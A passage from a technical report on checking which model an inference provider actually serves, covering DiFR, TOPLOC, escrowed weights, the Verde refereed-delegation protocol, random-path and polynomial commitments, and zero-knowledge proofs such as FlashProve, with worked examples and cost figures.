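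They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a sample from the changed system looks more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stricter version counts only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest samples. For the smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every change. Qwen3-30B-A3B was harder, perhaps because it sends each token through only some of its experts. The table gives the smallest tested number of tokens at which the stricter score reached 0.99 for that model:

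| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at four bits | 1,000 | 4 |
| KV cache at eight bits | 10,000 | 16 |
| Wrong seed | 100 | not detected |
| Temperature 1.1 | not detected | not detected |

The paper's summary gives 300 tokens as enough to detect four-bit weights, but that figure uses the ordinary AUC. Under the stricter measure, the score at 300 tokens is 0.977. The difference matters to an auditor who checks hundreds of replies and needs to keep false alarms rare.

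The honest samples in this experiment came from two kinds of NVIDIA chip, the A100 and the H200, and the variation between them hid the small change in temperature. When the verifier used the same chip and software as the provider, it could detect the change from a few thousand tokens.

Token-DiFR can also find faults unrelated to the weights. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that ignored the logits for 1% of tokens and picked one of the top two candidates at random. On the 30-billion-weight model, they could not detect the bug from the average score, but they detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens when they counted only the rarest and largest deviations. Anthropic's faults of August 2025 were of this general kind, and a Thai word in an English answer would score far below the token the verifier chose. Anthropic, where one of the paper's authors works, has the weights and the seeds,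 so it could have run such a check on its own traffic and would probably have found the cause sooner.

### What activations add

Activation-DiFR, the second method in the paper, compares activations instead of tokens, so it gets evidence even where both models choose the same token. The provider multiplies each set of activations by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps eight. The verifier applies the same matrix to its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. Random matrices of this kind usually preserve the distances between activations, at least roughly.

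The provider can keep these lists for only some tokens. Activation-DiFR needed an average of 0.31 bytes per token to detect a compressed cache in Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999 under the stricter measure, and TOPLOC needed 0.63. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100 and the verifier used an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't show who wrote the text, and it can't detect a wrong seed or temperature. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high. Activation-DiFR checks whether the right weights processed the text, and Token-DiFR uses the seed to check whether the provider picked the tokens properly.

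Activation-DiFR's short samples also help detect partial substitution. Even a short reply has more than four tokens, so the verifier should be able to judge each reply separately. By the earlier sampling rule, about 300 random checks are then usually enough to catch a provider that sends 1% of requests to a four-bit copy. To avoid flagging honest providers, though, the verifier would need a threshold with a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

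### Calibrating the tolerance

Under controlled conditions, changing a model's weights shifts its logits far more than rounding error in an unchanged model does. Pal and colleagues ran small Llama and Qwen models on three-token sequences and added up the differences across all the logits. Running the same model with different batch sizes gave a total of at most 10.9. One step of further training gave at least 471, and eight-bit weights gave at least 3,499. Eight-bit copies were nearly undetectable from text, but here their effect was over 300 times larger than that of changing the batch size.

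Honest replies vary much more when a service uses several chips and programs. Karvonen and colleagues ran the correct sixteen-bit weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B in two popular programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's library. When they checked the Hugging Face replies against vLLM, the average Token-DiFR score was 0.06. A four-bit copy running in vLLM scored 0.05. A verifier who tolerated the Hugging Face version would therefore have had trouble detecting quantization by the average score.

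The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they considered the difference too large to call numerical noise. They leave it to users to decide which differences are acceptable. For a regulator this is partly a policy decision, because someone has to decide whether test results still apply when the provider serves the model in a different program from the one the evaluator used. Karvonen and colleagues suggest fixing one reference setup, making a small known change to it, such as compressing the cache, and tolerating deviations no larger than the ones that change causes.

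The verifier also has to know that its calibration samples were generated honestly. If the provider supplied them, it could generate them with a quantized copy, and quantization would then look normal. The verifier should produce the samples itself or watch the provider do so, and repeat the process when the chips or the serving software change.

Any change smaller than the tolerance will pass, and collecting more text may not help. In the 30-billion-weight model, using a four-bit copy for 1% of the replies would raise the average score by about 0.0005, while moving the unaltered model from an H200 to an A100 raised it by about 0.02. Averaging over more replies would not separate the two effects, which is another reason to judge replies one at a time.

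### Seeds, prompts and samplers

Token-DiFR works only if the verifier can reproduce the provider's sampling exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that some programs, such as Ollama, don't draw a random number when only one candidate token survives the usual filters. A verifier whose software draws one anyway will use the wrong noise from then on. vLLM doesn't have this problem, and Karvonen and colleagues urge hosts of open models to adopt a common sampling method like vLLM's.

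Speculative decoding also makes verification harder. To save time, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. This can leave the output probabilities unchanged, so it is a legitimate technique, but the verifier also needs the small model and a record of how the server chose each token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to check one version but haven't tested it.

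The seed should come from the customer, the auditor or a fixed rule. Otherwise a provider might try several seeds and report whichever made a cheaper model's reply look best.

An auditor doesn't need the seed if it requests replies at temperature zero. The noise then drops out of the formula, and the provider should always pick the token with the highest logit. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, with about 500,000 tokens from each. They compared the hosts' scores with those of their own 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies.

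Groq came close to the sixteen-bit reference, although two of its four endpoints had failed the 2024 audit by Gao and colleagues. SiliconFlow was close to the eight-bit copy, which matched its advertised precision. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The verifier needs the full prompt, including any text the provider adds, to distinguish a changed prompt from changed weights.

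A temperature-zero audit can catch mistakes, but a dishonest provider could run the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at the other temperatures, which most customers use.

### Holding closed weights in escrow

Karvonen and colleagues say that their methods can't verify providers of closed models, because the verifier needs the weights. Ordinary customers therefore can't run the checks, but a developer could give a copy of the weights to a regulator or an escrow agent, a neutral party allowed to use them only for agreed purposes. Prime Intellect's trusted validators had a similar role, though the company had no need to hide the weights from them.

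An arrangement of this kind might work as follows:

1. Before the safety tests, the developer deposits the weights with the agent, along with the tokenizer, chat template, system prompt and sampling code. The agent hashes the files and compares them with the signed manifest.
2. The evaluator tests that copy, or confirms that the model it tested has the same hashes.
3. In production, the developer logs the full prompt, reply, seed and settings for every request, along with a short activation record. It regularly sends the agent a hash of the log, so that it can't change old entries.
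4. The agent picks entries at random, asks for their contents, runs the deposited model over them and reports only whether they match.

The log has to contain the replies that customers received. Otherwise, a developer could serve a cheaper model and fill the log with replies from the evaluated one. Auditors could pose as customers, keep the replies they receive and later ask to see the matching log entries. The developer wouldn't know which requests came from auditors, so it would have to log its replies accurately.

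The agent would need only modest computing power, because it would check only a sample of replies, in a single pass each. For a closed model the size of Llama 4 Maverick (800 gigabytes), it would need at least ten H100s to hold the weights and somewhat more to run the model.

Security would be the larger problem. The deposit creates a second copy of what may be the developer's most valuable asset, and thieves could attack whichever holder had the weaker defences. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters that protect the public service. If the model had dangerous abilities, this could do more harm than the substitution the escrow was meant to prevent. The escrow agent would also see customers' prompts, which may be confidential. With each update, the developer and agent would have to move and protect new files. INTELLECT-2's 62-gigabyte checkpoints took about 14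 minutes to reach the contributors. At that speed, 800 gigabytes would take about three hours.

Keeping the agent's machines inside the developer's building would reduce these risks. The weights would never leave the site, and the machines could send out only the results of the checks. But the developer would control the building, so the agent would need its own locks and seals to stop the developer from tampering with the machines.

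The agent could also run the model in a TEE whose measured code can't export the weights. Both sides would then have to trust the chipmaker, but only for the few machines that do the checking. The servers that answer customers wouldn't need TEEs, which would help developers whose AI chips lack them. The agent would have to calibrate its tolerance for each kind of chip, but Karvonen and colleagues measured honest variation only on NVIDIA chips.

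A developer that refuses to share its weights at all would need another way to show how far its logits were from the committed model's. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have the provider prove this distance for a random sample of requests, using a TEE or cryptographic methods like those in a later section. They calculate that auditing about 3,000 requests would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic, even if each check had only a 1% chance of recognising a bad reply.

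## Recomputing disputed steps: the Verde protocol

Two honest runs rarely agree exactly, so checks like TOPLOC and DiFR need a tolerance, which can let a small change to the model go undetected. If honest runs always gave identical numbers, the tolerance could be zero. An auditor could then ask a second party to repeat a request, and any difference would show that one of the two had cheated or made a mistake, but not which one. A referee could find out by running the model again, but a referee with enough computing power to do that would have little need for the second party.

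In refereed delegation, two or more parties run the same job. If their results differ, a referee without enough computing power to run the whole job finds the first step where they disagree and recomputes only that step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described the method in 2013 for ordinary computer programs. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, adapted it to neural networks in *Verde* (2025).

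### A dispute over 1,024 operations

Suppose a provider and a checker both claim to have run the same 1,024 operations on the same input. After each operation, each hashes everything it has computed so far. Their hashes match at the start and differ at the end, so there must be a first operation after which the hashes differ.

The referee begins by comparing the hashes after operation 512. If they match, the first difference comes later. If they don't, it comes at operation 512 or before. Either way, the referee can ignore half of the operations and look at the middle of the other half. If the provider departed from the model at operation 700, the search goes like this:

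| Round | Hashes compared after operation | Do they match? | First difference lies in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | no | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | no | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | no | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | yes | 700 |

The referee now asks for the inputs to operation 700, checks them against the hash that both parties gave for operation 699, and runs the operation itself. The party whose result differs from the referee's loses. Doubling the length of the job adds one round, so a job with a billion operations would take about 30 rounds.

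The search works only if the hashes never match again after they first differ. If each hash covered just the latest value, the two runs might happen to produce the same number at operation 768, and the referee would look in the wrong half. The two-party protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli et al.) prevents this by pairing each value with a hash of all the earlier ones.

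### Verde's two searches

Verde first finds the disputed step, then the disputed operation within it. The paper mostly discusses training, where a step is one weight update. In a chat service, a step would presumably be one pass through the model, which produces one token. At each level, the parties send the referee a whole list of hashes instead of halving the interval, because the lists are short and one long message is quicker than many short ones.

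Hashing the full state after every training step would take too long, since one hash takes about 15 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The parties can instead save 20 checkpoints over the whole run. If they disagree, they rerun the disputed twentieth, save 20 more checkpoints within it, and repeat this until they reach a single step. The repeated work comes to 1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 and so on, or about 5% of the run. Serving a model should require much less hashing, since the weights don't change.

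For the second search, each party makes a record of every operation in the disputed step. Each record contains the operation, the sources of its inputs, and the hashes of its input and output arrays. The party then combines the records in a Merkle tree. It hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is in the list, the party reveals the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, so that anyone can recompute the root. For a list of 1,024 records, the proof needs ten neighbouring hashes, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. The root is also the hash the party gave in the first search, so the party can't switch to a different set of records in the second.

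The referee compares the two records of the first operation on which the parties differ. If the records describe different operations, the referee consults the model's definition. If the inputs differ, it checks which input comes from the committed weights or from an earlier result that both parties accepted. The referee recomputes the operation only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that the whole model needs.

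A dispute over quantization should therefore be easy to settle. If a provider had loaded an eight-bit copy, one of its inputs would be a rounded weight matrix whose hash is not among those of the committed model, so the referee could decide the case by comparing hashes, without doing any multiplication.

The referee accepts an honest party's result even when every other party disagrees, which a majority vote can't guarantee. If all the parties are dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. For example, two hosts that both ran the same eight-bit copy would agree at every step, so there would be no dispute to resolve.

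### Making different GPUs agree

With ordinary software, two honest parties using different chips would probably get different results within the first few operations because of rounding, and the referee would be judging a harmless difference in the last decimal place. Verde therefore requires all honest parties to get the same result down to the last bit.

Arun and colleagues wrote a library for this, RepOps ("reproducible operators"), which fixes the order of additions. Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of many products. RepOps lets the chip compute different sums at the same time, but adds the products within each sum one by one in a fixed order. Other customers' requests in the same batch shouldn't affect the result, because they add new sums without changing the order of additions within the existing ones.

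The fixed order leaves some of the chip idle. The table shows how much RepOps added to the cost of running each model, compared with the standard PyTorch software:

| Model | NVIDIA GPU | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 74% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100, 40 GB | 84% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4 | 218% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% |
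| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% |

The paper's introduction gives a lower overhead, under 30%, for large matrix multiplications alone, but the overhead measured in the paper for these is about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090.

All of these tests used 32-bit numbers, because fewer chips follow a common rounding standard for 16-bit numbers. Commercial services usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so switching to RepOps as it stands would add more overhead than the table suggests. RepOps also worked only when the whole model ran on a single GPU. Spreading a model over many GPUs adds more sums, and the software would have to fix their order too. A company that uses several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would need a version of RepOps for each kind, and all the versions would have to round the same way.

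Arun and colleagues compare RepOps with a 2024 method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, which computes at a higher precision than it needs and then rounds. Rounding usually removes small differences. When a number is so close to a rounding boundary that a difference might remain, the first party records which way it rounded, and the second party rounds the same way. Training GPT-2 with this method took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, a smaller slowdown than RepOps had with Llama, but the records took up 18 megabytes per training step.

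An auditor would need a second run only for the replies it picked. But the provider would have to use reproducible arithmetic for every reply, because it mustn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick. For a model like the 8-billion-weight Llama, that would roughly double the cost of the whole service.

In return, the auditor would get a much more sensitive test. An eight-bit copy of the model would almost certainly fail an exact comparison, so the earlier sampling rule would apply even if the effect on each reply were very small. Both parties would still need the same prompt, seed and sampling code, and a faulty chip could cause a false alarm.

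### Opening random paths

Refereed delegation needs a second party that has the weights. If there isn't one, the auditor has to question the provider alone. The main protocol by Anchuri and colleagues makes the provider commit to its whole computation before it learns which parts the client will check:

1. After training, someone the client trusts publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the model's weights.
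2. For each request, the provider runs the model, builds a Merkle tree over all the activations, and sends its root to the client with the reply.
3. The client sends a random number, which determines a path through the network. The path starts at one output neuron and goes back layer by layer, each time to a random neuron among those that feed the current one.
4. For every neuron on the path, the provider reveals the activation, the activations and weights that feed it, and the hashes that prove they belong to the two trees.
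5. The client recomputes each neuron on the path and rejects the reply if any result is wrong.

The check in the last step is the basic formula of a neural network:

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

Here a_j is the activation of the neuron being checked, the a_i are the activations that feed it, the w_ij are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function.

Checking a path works better than checking scattered neurons would. Related models often have nearly the same activations in their early layers, but a path always passes through the late layers, where the models differ more. It also ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

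Anchuri and colleagues measured how far models' activations differ along such paths. They trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They gave both copies 3,522 photographs of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each. Even on the most similar path, the average difference was 0.070. For Llama-2-7B, they treated the chat version as the claimed model and the version without chat training as the substitute. Their weights differ by only about 5%. On 25 texts, the average difference grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last.

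A client wouldn't see quite these numbers, because it has no genuine run to compare with. The researchers compared the genuine model's activations with those the genuine weights produce from the substitute's activations. A client can check only whether the values the provider reveals follow from one another under the committed weights. Large differences make it likely that a substitute's values would fail this check, but the experiments support the check only indirectly and don't show how quantization would affect it.

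### What the path test guarantees

The formal claim, "other-model soundness", covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real activations. If the two models' outputs differ by more than a chosen amount, the chance that the client accepts is at most

ε_sep + ε_tst

The first term is the chance that models with clearly different outputs still have similar activations. The second is the chance that the path test misses a difference in the activations. Both have to be estimated from experiments, since no theorem bounds them for real models.

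Anchuri and colleagues say that the claim covers a quantized copy only if its outputs differ enough from the original's, so the claim may not cover an eight-bit copy.

A provider could also run another model and invent activations that fit the committed weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried several such attacks, and none succeeded. In one, an optimiser searched for inputs to Llama-2-7B that would lead to the desired output, and they then tested about 3.5 million paths. The closest forgery differed from the genuine activations by 0.373 on average. In another, they swapped the scores of the most and least likely next tokens and adjusted the activations to match, which reduced the average difference to 0.031. They say that better attacks may exist.

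They also describe a weakness that more experiments can't remove. A provider could alter a single neuron and compute everything after it correctly. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a random path would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of including the altered one. The client would need about 12,000 independent paths for that one reply to have a 95% chance of catching the change. Protecting language models against providers that cheat in arbitrary ways remains an open problem.

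The method takes the provider little time. On an RTX 3090, committing to the activations of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and the client needed about 12 milliseconds to check a 3.4-megabyte proof. On the same machine, zkLLM, a system that proves every operation cryptographically, took 388 seconds to make a proof, though its proof was only 183 kilobytes.

Storage could be a larger burden than computation. The provider commits to 192 arrays with 4,096 numbers per row. If each row belongs to one token and each number takes two bytes, the arrays take up about 1.6 megabytes per token, or nearly 500 megabytes for a 300-token reply. The provider must either keep all of this until the client has chosen a path or run the request again and get exactly the same activations, which would again require reproducible arithmetic.

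For a closed model, the openings are a bigger obstacle because each one reveals some of the weights in plain form. By size, a single path exposes roughly one ten-thousandth of Llama-2-7B, so an auditor who checked thousands of paths would collect a large part of the model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping each opening in a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the numbers are consistent without revealing them. They expect this to take much less computation than proving the whole computation, but they haven't built it.

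### Polynomial commitments

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, replace the hashes with polynomials, which gives shorter proofs. Suppose the provider wants to commit to the values 2, 5 and 10 at positions 1, 2 and 3. The polynomial f(X) = X² + 1 passes through all three. To prove that the third value is 10, the provider subtracts 10 from the polynomial and divides by X − 3:

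(X² + 1 − 10) / (X − 3) = X + 3

The division leaves no remainder because the claim is true. If the provider claimed 11, there would be a remainder.

The verifier tests the equation at one secret point that nobody knows, using encrypted values, so it doesn't need the whole polynomial. If the secret point were 7, the left side would be f(7) − 10 = 40, and the right side would be (7 − 3) × (7 + 3), which is also 40. A provider that learned the secret point could make up a number that passed this test for a false claim, so its commitments would no longer be binding. Someone therefore has to create the point, publish encrypted values derived from it, and destroy the original. Several parties can share this task so that none of them ever knows the point.

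The real scheme uses polynomials with several variables, to match the shape of the arrays inside a language model, and arranges the commitments in a tree. The verifier chooses some values in some layers. It checks each value's inputs against the commitment and recomputes the value from the model's weights, allowing for rounding. The verifier needs the relevant weights but no GPU.

For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on an A100, the provider's part added 98.6 milliseconds, or 0.97%, to a run of about 10 seconds. Checking took about 12 milliseconds. The method detected 96% of the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, while TOPLOC detected 83%. When providers quietly reduced the weights to four bits, the method detected 90% of the attacks and TOPLOC detected 62%. The researchers designed several of the attacks to barely change the last layer, which is the only one TOPLOC examines.

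Apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, a false computation passes with a probability of at most

1 − p[1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

Here p is the chance that the verifier picks a particular tampered layer, ρ is the share of wrong values in that layer, and k is the number of values the verifier samples there. If the verifier picks the layer half the time, 1% of its values are wrong, and the verifier samples 100 of them, it catches the provider at least 32% of the time. If only one value in thousands is wrong, the chance is far smaller, as with the random paths. The verifier doesn't count a value as wrong if its error is smaller than the tolerance.

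The choice of layers also has to be unpredictable. The software normally favours layers where tampering would affect the output most. When the choice was fixed and the attacker knew it, every attack escaped detection, although only 4% both escaped and changed the output. With a fully random choice, 20% escaped, but 11% both escaped and changed the output. Baser and colleagues recommend mixing fixed and random choices.

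### Finding a second party

Verde requires at least one honest party that has the weights, repeats the computation and is willing to dispute a wrong result. Such a party is fairly easy to find for an open model. For example, two competing hosts of Llama could check each other's replies, and each would have a motive to expose the other's errors. But Arun and colleagues warn that parties may collude or suffer the same fault, for instance because they rent machines in the same data centre.

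When one company holds a closed model, nobody else can repeat the computation. Having two of the company's own teams check each other might reveal a compiler bug like Anthropic's, but it wouldn't help if the company decided to serve a cheaper model. A cloud company that resells the model might be able to rerun requests if it has the weights. But it has little reason to start a dispute, because it earns money from the model and the developer could end the arrangement.

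The escrow agent from the previous section is a more plausible second party, since it would already have the committed weights. But if it reported a mismatch without using Verde, the developer could blame the agent's software or its choice of tolerance, and a regulator without the weights couldn't tell who was right. With Verde, the regulator could referee the dispute by checking one operation. It would see that operation's input arrays, which might include a small part of the weights, but not the rest of the model.

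The agent's pay would also have to reward real checking. If it earned money only by winning disputes, it would earn nothing when the developer was honest, and it might stop checking. If it earned a flat fee, it could save work by copying the developer's hashes, which would look exactly like the result of an honest rerun. The agent should therefore commit to its own result before it sees the developer's. The regulator could also include a few replies it knew to be wrong, and refuse to pay an agent that approved them.

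## Cryptographic proof of a reply: FlashProve

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its weights produced a particular reply while keeping those weights secret. The proof reveals only that the computation was correct, so a customer can check the reply without the weights, a GPU or a second party to repeat the work. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that every other kind of evidence requires trust in hardware, other parties or statistics, while a proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions.

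On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that makes such proofs for Llama 4 Maverick. The authors of Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) include researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. In outline, systems of this kind work as follows:

1. The provider converts the model to integer arithmetic and publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
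2. For each request, it runs the converted model and commits to the intermediate values.
3. It proves that every matrix product is correct and that every other step follows a fixed table.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply.

### Turning the model into integers

A proof needs an exact definition of the right answer. Verde gets one by fixing the order of additions, but proof systems usually switch to whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. If a machine counts in tenths, the earlier sum of 100, 0.4 and 0.4 becomes 1,000 + 4 + 4, which is always 1,008. The software still has to round some results to keep the numbers short, but the model's definition specifies exactly how.

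The proof's arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, much as TOPLOC's does. If it wrapped at 13, 5 × 5 would come out as 12 instead of 25, and a provider could pass off 12 as the true product. The provider must therefore also prove that no value was large enough to wrap. Solberg's system, Sable, wraps at about 2.1 billion, and some sums inside a language model reach half of that. FlashProve uses 64-bit numbers, which leave more room.

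### Sumcheck on a two-by-two product

Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication. Sumcheck, a method from 1992, lets a verifier check a product without redoing the multiplication. Sable uses it, as did an earlier system called zkLLM.

Suppose the provider multiplies activations A by weights B and claims that the product is C:

| Matrix | Row 0 | Row 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
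| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| C | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The verifier first reduces the four claims in C to one. It picks a random row and a random column, which don't have to be among the real ones. Say it picks row 2 and column 3. Each entry of A grows by 2 from row 0 to row 1, so continuing that straight line gives (5, 6) for row 2. Extending B and C in the same way gives (8, 10) for column 3 of B and 100 for the entry of C at row 2 and column 3. If C is correct, multiplying row 2 of A by column 3 of B must give that entry, and it does: 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

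The verifier can work out the 100 from C but doesn't have the weights, so the provider has to prove the sum. Number its two terms z = 0 and z = 1. The first factors, 5 and 6, lie on the line 5 + z, and the second factors, 8 and 10, lie on the line 8 + 2z. The exchange goes like this:

1. The provider sends the polynomial g(z) = (5 + z)(8 + 2z) = 2z² + 18z + 40.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
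3. The verifier picks a random z, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The provider gives the values of the two lines at z = 4, which are 9 and 16, and the verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

The 9 is a combination of the entries of A, and the 16 is a combination of the weights in B. The provider committed to both matrices beforehand, so it can prove that each combination is correct without sending the matrix.

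Suppose the provider claims that the last entry of C is 51 instead of 50. The entry at row 2 and column 3 becomes 106, so the provider needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, such as 2z² + 18z + 43. At z = 4 this polynomial equals 147, but 9 × 16 is still 144, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than two values of z, so the false claim passes only if the verifier picks one of those values, and Sable picks from about 2^124 numbers.

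Longer sums need more rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds.

The customer doesn't have to be present, because the software computes each "random" number by hashing everything the provider has committed to so far. The provider can't choose the numbers freely, and others can check the finished proof later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a SNARK, or a zkSNARK if it also keeps the provider's data secret.

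### Lookup tables and encoded weights

Some steps, such as rounding, don't reduce easily to addition and multiplication. For these, the system has a table of every allowed input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. This kind of proof is called a "lookup argument", which a16z crypto's *Approaching the ‘lookup singularity’* describes as a key tool of modern proof design.

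Sable uses a lookup argument called LogUp. As a simplified example, suppose the table contains the numbers 1 to 6 and the provider used 2, 5 and 2 again. The provider states how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests this equation at a random X:

1/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5) + 1/(X − 2) = 2/(X − 2) + 1/(X − 5)

The left side has one term for each value used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by its count. If the provider had used a 9, the left side would contain 1/(X − 9), and nothing on the right could match it. (In arithmetic that wraps at a prime p, the extra term would disappear if the provider used the 9 exactly p times. One long text in Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p, so the software splits them into smaller groups.)

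The commitment has to stop the provider from changing a few values without being caught. With the random paths of the previous section, a single altered neuron could easily escape notice. FlashProve and Sable avoid this with Reed–Solomon codes. In Sable, the provider treats its values as points on a polynomial and records the polynomial's value at twice as many places. Two different polynomials agree at fewer than half of these places, so changing even one value changes more than half of the encoded list. The provider puts the list in a Merkle tree, and a modest number of random openings is enough to detect a change. Sable uses 153 openings, and by Solberg's analysis a false statement has about a 1 in 10^31 chance of passing.

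### From GPT-2 to Llama 4 Maverick

Proofs of this kind used to be far too slow for large models. In 2023 the venture capital firm a16z crypto estimated that proving a computation generally took about a million times as much work as doing it. Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) proved runs of models with up to 13 billion weights in less than 15 minutes each. A year later, zkGPT took about 22 seconds on a CPU to prove a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model. According to Solberg, neither system defined exactly which integer model the provider was supposed to be serving. As recently as February 2026, Pal and colleagues reported that their method, which has somewhat weaker guarantees, was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof then available for Llama-2-7B.

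Anthropic tested FlashProve on a copy of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party had quantized to four bits. These are the main measurements, most of them from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Longest text, including the prompt | 1,024 tokens |
| Committing to the weights, once | 39 minutes |
| Proving on one H100, in batches | 110 tokens per second |
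| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Size of each proof | 18.8 MB |
| Checking a proof on one CPU thread | 21 seconds |
| Checking a proof on 24 threads | 17 seconds |

The speed of 110 tokens per second counts every token in the 1,024-token window and applies to batches of 24 requests. At that rate, a batch takes almost four minutes. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that was tested on Meta's model but is otherwise unrelated to it. In the rival method, the server does no extra work because the customer's machine checks the matrix products as they arrive and runs part of the model itself.

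FlashProve seems to be much faster than its direct competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one competitor, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. That would make FlashProve roughly 900 times as fast on a single request, though Anthropic made the comparison itself and the hardware may have differed.

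The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model, and its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens, far more than FlashProve. It launched in August 2026 with $20 million from investors, claiming to have solved a problem that people thought impossible. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the company labelled its benchmarks "alpha" results. Attestable has not published its code, so outsiders can't yet test any of this.

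FlashProve appears to fulfil Anthropic's public commitment to prototype provable inference, but the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap had explored a different method, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve with Claude, and the code's public page describes it as an unmaintained research project.

### What it would cost to use

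FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM takes to process the same text, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load Anthropic tested. Ticong points out that this baseline is prompt processing, and writing a reply takes perhaps three to five times as much GPU time per token. For a request made up mostly of the model's reply, proving might therefore take roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as writing.

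Proving every reply still takes too much compute. A service that handled a billion tokens a day, all in short requests, would need about 105 H100s running continuously just to make the proofs.

Proving only a random sample of replies would take much less compute. An auditor needs about 300 checks to catch a provider that diverts 1% of requests, and one H100 could make those proofs in about 47 minutes. If the provider regularly committed to its log, as in the escrow arrangement, it could make the proofs overnight, so customers wouldn't have to wait.

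Each commitment also covers only 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests, after which the provider has to make a new one. This is presumably because each proof opens a few entries of the encoded weights and uses up some of the random padding that hides them. The limit hardly matters for an auditor who samples a few hundred requests a month, but a provider that proved every reply on 1,000 GPUs would reach it in less than two days.

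### When the customer's reply doesn't match

FlashProve proves what the integer model would write if it always chose the token with the highest score. Commercial services usually run models in floating-point rather than integer arithmetic and pick tokens with some randomness. The reply a customer receives may therefore differ from the one the provider can prove, even if the provider is honest.

Anthropic measured how often the integer model's top token differs from that of the sixteen-bit model. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, the rates were 6.8% and 9.4%. If the lower rate applied to a reply of 100 tokens and each position were independent, the chance of a match throughout would be

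0.932^100 ≈ 0.0009

or about 0.1%. The models may agree more often on text that one of them wrote, so this is only a rough guide. But when Anthropic's researchers scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software, none matched the integer model's top choice at every position. Ticong rightly calls this a compatibility problem and not evidence of substitution.

By default, FlashProve avoids the problem by checking only the token that follows the window. This proves very little about a longer reply, because another model could have written the rest. Checking every token takes no measurable extra time, presumably because the model has to process the whole window anyway. But an exact check of every token would reject nearly every honest reply from ordinary software.

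FlashProve also offers a looser policy, which accepts tokens other than the integer model's top choice if their scores stay within set limits. In the earlier example, the prompt "The sky is" gave scores of 2.0 for "blue", 1.5 for "clear", 1.0 for "grey" and −1.0 for "falling". A limit of 1.2 below the top score would accept the first three words and reject "falling". But a cheaper model could also have generated "grey", so the proof shows only that the reply's scores under the committed model are within the limits, not that the committed model generated the reply.

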